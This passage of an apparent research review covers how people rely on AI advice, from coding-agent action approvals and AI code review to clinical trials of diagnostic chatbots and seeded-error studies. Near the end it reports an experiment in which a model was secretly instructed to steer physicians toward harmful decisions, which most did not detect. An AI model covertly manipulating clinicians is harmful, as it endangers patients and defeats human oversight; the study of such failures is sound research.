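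The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no change, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new one. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most.

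As trials become harder to run, researchers are using self-reports instead. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) doubts the size of the reported gains. Its staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of the value AI had added to their work.

### Reviewing the work of agents

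In the security experiments above, people mostly received code and decided whether to use it. A coding agent does more of the work before a person checks it. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vibe Coding* how a developer gives such a tool a task, and the tool reads the project, changes files, runs tests and repeats until it finishes or needs help. In what they call vibe coding, the developer checks the result only by running the program, without ever reading the code. Every working program in the OAuth task would have passed that check, whether or not it was secure.

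A developer who accepts a code suggestion can still delete it before the program runs, but when a developer approves an agent's request to run a command or open a file, the agent acts immediately. The command may erase data or the file may contain passwords, and the finished code may show no trace of either. If the developer has switched off these requests, the agent is no longer advising on those actions, because they happen before anyone can reject them.

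Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among all respondents, 36% said they often approved access to the internet or outside services this way, the most common type, and 21% said the same of reading passwords and other sensitive files.

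People who gave agents more freedom tended to check fewer requests. Developers who knew about the risks also tended to check less. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which may affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve.

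These are self-reports from volunteers, and a quick approval is overreliance only if the action was wrong. Still, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line reading cannot keep up with the code agents produce, so part of the problem is the amount of code.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then observed 14 of them using Gemini CLI, a command-line coding tool, on tasks that did not mention security. None of the 14 included a security requirement in their first request, although they had just discussed security in the interview. Two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out. One of them saw that a function for editing user profiles took the user's identity from the request and not from the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other 12 either did not review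 the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. The study had no comparison group working without the tool, so Bappy and colleagues cannot measure how much error the tool added.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested whether labelling code as AI-assisted changed how 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed it. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained seeded errors. The researchers randomly varied whether a note said that the author had used AI and whether it described the author as junior or senior. The AI label changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments, but reviewers rated identical code as better and more secure when the note described the author as senior. The study did not use the number of bugs found as an outcome, and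 some reviewers may have overlooked the mention of AI, which was part of a short text beside the code.

A direct test would seed mistakes in agent-written changes and measure the added error. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a platform that does part of this for teaching, inserting small bugs into generated code so that students practice finding them. For working developers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers as future work.

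Some teams may hand the review to another AI system. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) measures how well these systems find bugs that people had already found in real projects. The best one, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs found before the code entered the project and 64.2% of those found afterwards, counting only its top five comments. The benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody found. In some of the failures, the reviewing system had relied on a misleading description of the change, so a second AI system can also be misled about the code.

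## Trials of chatbot help in diagnosis and treatment

By 2024, many US health systems were offering their physicians a chatbot, often with little or no training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of whether access alone improves diagnosis. Physicians received GPT-4's ordinary advice, with no deliberately planted errors. Access made little difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher.

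### GPT-4 with and without a physician

The researchers recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023. Of these, 26 were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who have not. Half of the 50 physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. All 50 could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate.

The physicians each had an hour for up to six vignettes describing real patients. The vignettes were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each vignette, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group it came from.

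The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between vignettes, the researchers estimated a gain of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Sánchez points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

The researchers then gave the same vignettes to GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians with normal resources. The confidence interval for that difference is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model gave only 18 answers.

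### Underreliance or poor use?

The physicians who had GPT-4 scored far below the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone. This gap does not show underreliance, because the physicians never saw the answers that earned that score. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds and pasted in each vignette with its questions, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. Someone who only asks what causes a lacy purple rash will get a less useful reply than someone who enters the whole case.

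Goh and colleagues suggest that training physicians to write prompts might help. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had used a language model at most once before the trial. Physicians who used language models more than once a month scored an estimated 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others scored an estimated half a point lower, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that experience mattered.

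The scoring may also have favored the model. Findings for and against the three diagnoses could earn up to 12 points per vignette, while the correct final diagnosis earned two. GPT-4 can fill in every part of such a form within seconds. A physician with about ten minutes per case may know why a diagnosis is unlikely but not write down every reason. The results for the final diagnosis alone were more favorable to the physicians with GPT-4. Their odds of getting it at least partly right were 1.9 times those of the control group, though the confidence interval (0.9 to 4.0) is consistent with no effect.

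Other proposed explanations do involve underreliance. Physicians may have held on to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. To test them, the researchers would have had to count how often in the saved chats GPT-4 suggested the right diagnosis and the physician chose another.

Radiology provides clearer evidence of underreliance, where the AI's output does not depend on how the physician phrases a question. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about his team's randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of separating diseased from healthy cases, but AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect",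 meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

### Treatment decisions and purpose-built assistants

Goh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on treatment decisions, and this time it helped. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, they randomly assigned 92 physicians, 46 per group, to use either GPT-4 and normal resources or normal resources alone. The physicians answered questions about five patient cases. Experts wrote the cases and agreed on the scoring through a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its judgments over several rounds.

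GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review. Physicians who had GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

The participants and the model were much the same as in the diagnosis trial, so a general unwillingness to take advice from a chatbot cannot fully explain the earlier result. The review suggests that the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used GPT-4 could explain the difference. A treatment plan has many parts, so a model might help by reminding a physician of a missing one, without having to change the physician's mind. But longer answers may also score higher on a scoring sheet with many items, whether or not they would help the patient.

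Everett and colleagues addressed the prompting explanation in *From Tool to Teammate* by building a custom version of GPT-4. It had standing instructions to work through a case with the clinician, so that the quality of the exchange depended less on the clinician's skill with chatbots. The model gave its opinion before the clinician did in one version and afterwards in the other. Clinicians scored higher with either version than with conventional resources.

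*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized experiment from 2026, had a similar result in a more lifelike setting. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 simulated consultations without AI (65%) and 105 of 140 with it (75%). The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6), about one more correct answer for every eight consultations.

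Physicians can therefore benefit from a model's advice, but a physician working with a model may still do worse than the model alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues found across many fields. Similarly, a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

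### An automatic second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Vignettes leave out most of what happens in a clinic, including the patient's outcome. Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a model on real visits. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya, often without a senior colleague to consult.

Penda's first advisory system used fixed decision trees to give reminders about common conditions, but the trees could not cover the variety of patients. Penda then tried an early assistant based on a language model. Penda's staff concluded that the next version should step in at important moments without causing alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

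The result was AI Consult, which is part of the software where clinicians keep patient records. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, describe how it works. While the clinician fills in the record, the software sends the entries to GPT-4o without the patient's name or other identifiers. The clinician does not have to ask a question. The model compares the entries with its instructions, which refer to Kenyan treatment guidelines, and returns one of three signals:

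- green, if it finds no problem
- yellow, for a minor issue
- red, for a critical concern

The clinician can read the explanation and copy parts of it into the record, or ignore it. This design requires no skill at prompting, and the advice appears only after the clinician has written something down.

OpenAI worked with Penda on the first large study of the tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. Both organizations had an interest in a good result.

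A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her find an unusual whoosh in an infant's heartbeat, which she said she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

### Effects on patients

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether fewer errors led to healthier patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

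Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that AI Consult reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The raw percentages are misleading if failures were more common at some clinics.

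The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Most patients also recover from the illnesses that bring them to a primary care clinic, which limits how much any adviser could achieve within two weeks.

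A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, led with this result in the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

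Officers could copy the model's text into their records, so better records don't necessarily mean better decisions. The researchers mostly found no improvement in the specific decisions they examined. Among patients with a fever, for example, 46% received correct antibiotic treatment without AI Consult and 42% with it, where correct treatment could mean prescribing none. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

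### Serious alerts that clinicians did not follow

Unlike the vignette trials, the same trial directly examined how people responded to individual pieces of advice. For each of 1,000 red alerts, the panel judged the model's advice, what the clinical officer did about it, and whether the officer's decision was justified.

| Panel's judgment | Red alerts (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
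| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Officer followed it in part | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Officer's decision justified | 284 |
| Officer's decision not justified | 716 |

These totals show that officers underrelied on the advice in at least 44% of these alerts, ignoring some or all of a sound warning without a reason that the panel accepted. The panel considered 716 decisions unjustified. At most 82 of them concerned advice that was neutral or worse, so at least 634 concerned sound advice. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. Even if all 195 were among the 634, officers ignored some or all of the advice in the other 439.

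Overreliance on the red alerts must have been much rarer, since only 42 contained advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate, and officers may have rejected some of it. Officers could also over-rely on AI Consult when it shows green for a wrong treatment plan, because they may take green as approval. A review of red alerts would not find these cases.

The panel may also have applied a stricter standard than a busy clinic can meet. An officer might skip a recommended test because the patient cannot pay for it, and the record may not mention this. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that clinicians simply do what the AI tells them.

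Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths). Independent reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Simulations run after the first results suggested that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

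### Models that outperform the physicians who check them

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind current models. In May, Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) described a study in which another OpenAI model diagnosed 67% of emergency cases correctly or nearly correctly, compared with 55% for physicians. In October, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that found a much larger gap.

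Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs a language model as a simulated panel of physicians who discuss a case and decide what to do next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes how the researchers tested it in a setting that resembles a real consultation more closely than a vignette does. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and hid most of the information. The solver, human or AI, must ask questions and order tests, and a second language model, the Gatekeeper, reveals only what the solver requests. The solver decides when to stop and commit to a diagnosis.

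EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who could not. On more typical emergency department cases, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas in practice a specialist or a team would usually handle a case from the first set. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, also notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. The ordinary chatbots that physicians consult may therefore also diagnose better than the one in the 2024 trial.

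The comparison does not show how physicians and MAI-DxO would perform together, because no physician in it received the system's advice. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, may not show this either. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will also test how well the system sorts emergency waiting room patients by urgency.

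### The cost of rejecting advice

When the adviser is more accurate than the person checking it, rejecting advice becomes risky too. Let m be the share of cases in which the model is right. Suppose the physician replaces a share r of its right answers with wrong ones, and corrects a share c of its wrong answers. Review improves on the model only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

(1 − m)c > m·r

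If a model is right 55% of the time, a physician who overrules 10% of its right answers must correct about 12% of its wrong ones to match the model's accuracy. If the model is right 83% of the time, the same physician must correct about 49% of its wrong answers, because there are more right answers to overrule and fewer wrong ones to correct.

Someone who solves 36% of such cases alone may find it hard to correct half of the errors. It is possible, though, because recognizing that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit can be easier than finding the right one, and a physician may know things that the model does not. Goh and colleagues caution against using language models for diagnosis without a physician, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts in the study's vignettes, whereas with a real patient someone must first notice those facts.

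The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although in medicine some do more harm than others. Overruling a correct suggestion may only delay a diagnosis by a day, while accepting a wrong one may lead to a dangerous operation. A hospital could reasonably want physicians to reject more advice than would maximize accuracy, if they mostly reject suggestions that could do serious harm. In other cases rejecting the advice is more dangerous, as it would have been for the infant in Nairobi if Njeri had ignored a correct warning.

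Telling physicians to trust AI more, or less, shifts c and r together. Someone who accepts more advice will overrule fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones. To improve on the model, physicians have to be selective about which suggestions they reject. Rajpurkar's team found that AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and did harm when it was uncertain, so he proposes doing part of this selection in advance. The AI would read the cases in which it was confident. Physicians would read the rest and see the AI's output only when they were unsure. The AI would no longer be an adviser in the cases it read alone, and its errors would reach patients unless someone else caught them.

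## Trials in which physicians were given wrong advice

The GPT-4 trials described above measured the net effect of the model's advice, right or wrong. To learn how physicians respond to wrong advice from a chatbot, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong. The surest way to get such cases is to insert errors into the advice deliberately.

### Seeded errors in a trial in Pakistan

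Qazi, Ali and colleagues planted errors in language model advice in a randomized trial that ran from June to August 2025, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically, so if training protects people against wrong advice, it should have protected these physicians.

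Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, look at recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for 22 of the physicians and inserted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases for the other 22. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

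Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), resembles the one Goh and colleagues used. The table gives the results, with the preprint's confidence intervals.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
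| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are a little larger than the unadjusted ones (11.6 and 14.4 points). Either way, the effect is large for such a small trial, which the researchers designed to detect a difference of 8 points. The top-choice result is easier to interpret because, in the overall score, a physician who accepts one wrong diagnosis may also lose points for the findings that support it and the tests that follow from it.

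Both averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the whole difference must come from half of the cases:

14.0 points × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points

This estimate is an inference that the trial did not report, and it assumes that one case did not affect the next. A physician who noticed an error might have stopped trusting the sound recommendations too. If that had lowered the score on each unaltered case by 4 points, the effect on the altered cases would be 24 points. The estimate also averages over physicians who never opened the recommendations. If 30% of physicians ignored them throughout, the loss among those who opened them would be about 40 points.

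The trial compared wrong chatbot advice with right advice, and trained physicians performed much worse with the wrong advice. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked unaided, so the trial does not show whether, or by how much, physicians given wrong advice would have done better without the chatbot.

Half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, far more than a physician would expect from a model worth consulting. The direction in which this affects the result is unclear. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so rarer errors might be harder to catch, though they would also do less damage overall.

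*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested whether warnings help. The 72 participants, all physicians trained in AI, could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating from three other language models, color-coded green, yellow or red. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of that gain may have come from accepting correct advice more readily, since the ratings covered all six cases.

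### The same wrong diagnosis, with the AI hidden and shown

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an experiment from Madrid by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, provides the comparison missing from the Pakistani trial. As described above, the assistant raised physicians' adjusted accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. The researchers also looked separately at the consultations in which the assistant was wrong.

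Thirteen family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by a language model. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to each consultation and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions while it was under way. The researchers randomized, for each case, whether the physician could see the display. When the display was off, the assistant kept running and the researchers saved its suggestions, so they could count how often physicians made the same mistake as the assistant without having seen it.

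| When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 47 | 51 |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched it | 19 (40.4%) | 29 (56.9%) |
| Same, after adjustment | 38.8% | 55.8% |

Physicians who saw the AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in more than half of cases, but in about 39% of cases they would have given it anyway. The estimated effect of seeing the suggestion is the remaining 17 points. Without the hidden suggestions, the researchers would have had only the second column, and readers might have attributed all of these wrong diagnoses to the AI.

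A plausible reason for so much agreement is that the assistant had only the information from the consultation. If the physician never asked about a recent flight, for example, both would miss that clue to a blood clot in the lung and might diagnose the same more common illness.

The 17-point increase may be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 37 (p = 0.09). The preprint, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro's *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), reported a significant effect from the same 260 consultations (p = 0.02). It also reported higher accuracies, 67.3% without the assistant and 82.6% with it. The estimated odds ratio for adopting a wrong suggestion barely changed between the versions, from 1.94 to 2.08, but its confidence interval became much wider. The finding is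 weak evidence because it loses significance when the same data are analysed differently, although its direction is consistent with other experiments.

The 17 points are also not quite an added error as defined earlier, because the researchers counted diagnoses that matched the assistant's wrong one. If a physician would have made a different wrong diagnosis alone but switched to the assistant's, the count rises even though the physician made no extra mistake.

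Physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases and 44 points better on the hardest quarter. The researchers had classified cases as easy or hard by how well unaided physicians did on them, so a case on which those physicians happened to be lucky would count as easy and then seem to go worse with AI. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for showing the assistant only when it is needed.

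The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and provided the license for the experiment. The authors published the data and analysis code, so outsiders can check the calculations. Physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic with ordinary reference sources.

### A worked calculation of added error

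Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report enough counts in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to calculate the added error directly. In their study of skin disease, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 answers. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answers. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers, and the invitation did not mention that some were wrong.

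Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The paper reports the relevant counts separately for different kinds of disagreement.

| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong alone | 171 (26.6%) | 44 (47.8%) |
| Physician wrong after seeing CORA | 67 (10.4%) | 61 (66.3%) |
| Change in wrong answers | −16.1 points | +18.5 points |

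The added error is the last figure in the table:

66.3% − 47.8% = 18.5 points

Chanda and colleagues asked physicians for an answer before showing them CORA's. Seventeen times, a physician who had been right abandoned that answer after seeing CORA's wrong one. Physicians were wrong in 66% of the cases where CORA was wrong, but most of those physicians were already wrong before they saw its answer. Without the first answers, Chanda and colleagues could not have known which physicians had abandoned a right answer.

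The average improved because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If correct advice from a less accurate system helped as much, and wrong advice harmed as much, the advice would leave the average unchanged when the system was right about 53% of the time. However, people would probably stop trusting a system that was wrong so often. The second group in the Pakistani trial received advice that was right 50% of the time, which is close to that level, but the physicians, vignettes and errors in that trial were different.

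Underreliance led to more wrong answers than overreliance did. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of them (36%) the physician kept the wrong answer. In 48 cases the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of them (35%) the physician switched. These rates are almost equal, but *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an older experiment in which physicians accepted correct suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones.

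When physicians judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the comparison was not randomized. A physician already leaning towards CORA's answer may have been more willing to see support for it.

No physicians answered the questions twice without help, so some of the changes may come from taking a second look. The physicians also had to judge every passage before revising, which is more checking than they would likely have to do in a busy clinic. With less checking, they might have missed more of CORA's errors or dismissed more of its correct answers.

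### Matching wrong advice and being misled by it

Rates of overreliance vary widely across other recent experiments, partly because researchers count different things. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed tissue samples with and without an image-reading AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist's final answer matched its mistake in 93 of them (78%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, a tenth of the 120, the pathologist switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

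In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They replaced a correct judgment with an incorrect one in 38 of 560 assessments, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate among wrong suggestions must be higher, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. Experts switched between correct and incorrect judgments only 67 times, and 38 of those switches made the answer worse.

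People may not notice whether AI advice has made their answers better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, but their ratings did not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence.

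In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4. The researchers did not correct the model's errors.

| GPT-4's output | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists matched |
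|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column separate wrong diagnoses with sound explanations from wrong diagnoses with faulty explanations. For the list of five, a match means the radiologist gave the model's first choice.

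The evidence is mixed for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. Radiologists matched wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 showed its reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%) or ranked five (65% for its first choice), so the three groups saw different errors. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. As in the pathology study, radiologists who matched a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the model.

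AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong output from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their unaided accuracy. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9%, but the change was not statistically significant.

Physicians do not always abandon a wrong suggestion when they see evidence against it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. The physicians' attitudes to AI, and how reliable they thought it was, made no difference.

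### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to treating these results as evidence that physicians are especially prone to trust machines. Physicians also make more mistakes when a colleague gives them wrong information, so a drop in accuracy after wrong AI advice does not by itself show automation bias.

Two experiments tested whether attributing advice to an AI changes how physicians respond to it. In one by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered physicians' accuracy under either label. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, who adopted recommendations at nearly the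 same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them. The Pakistani trial had no group that received the same errors from a colleague, so it cannot show that its physicians trusted the advice because it came from a machine.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu add that the right response to advice depends on whether the physician or the AI is more accurate, and on whether they make different errors. Combining these conditions gives four zones, each with a different recommended use of the advice.

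| | Mostly the same errors | Mostly different errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician more accurate** | The AI adds little, so the physician can rely on their own judgment | The physician keeps their own answer by default and uses the AI to catch oversights |
| **AI more accurate** | Overruling the AI usually does harm, so the physician should mostly accept its answer | The physician starts from the AI's answer but overrules it when there is a specific reason |

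The dermatology study falls in the bottom row. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, and the physicians alone in 521. With CORA's help the physicians got 608 right, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. But in 48 cases the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have got 692. The physicians needed to defer to CORA more often overall and also to reject more of its wrong answers.

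In the Madrid experiment, physicians' errors overlapped more with the assistant's. In 39% of the assistant's errors, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis without seeing its answer, so independent judgment would not have caught these errors. A hospital that relies on physicians to catch an AI's errors needs to know how often physicians make the same errors on their own, which measures of automation bias do not include.

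In a 2026 article summarized in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan make a related proposal to test whether a person and an AI together perform better than a person reasoning alone. Both CORA and the Madrid assistant pass this test. The Pakistani trial does not allow the comparison because nobody in it worked alone. The test is reasonable for deciding whether to buy a system, but a hospital would also want to know if the system leads physicians to abandon right answers, as CORA does despite passing.

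The objection is a persuasive criticism of the label "automation bias", and it is fair to physicians, who may have good reasons to follow an adviser that is usually right. It is less reassuring to anyone who relies on physicians to stop bad advice. If they would also have accepted a colleague's wrong advice, human review lets errors through from both kinds of adviser. A physician also needs to know which zone applies, and that can change with the type of case and with each new model. In the Pakistani trial, past experience with GPT-4o would have been a poor guide to recommendations that the researchers had altered.

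*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which physicians discussed cases with a language model. In one condition, researchers had secretly instructed the model to steer them towards harmful decisions. The physicians made such decisions far more often than when the model steered them towards correct ones. Experience did not clearly protect physicians, and most of those who made harmful decisions reported nothing unusual about the AI.

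## Fabricated citations in court filings

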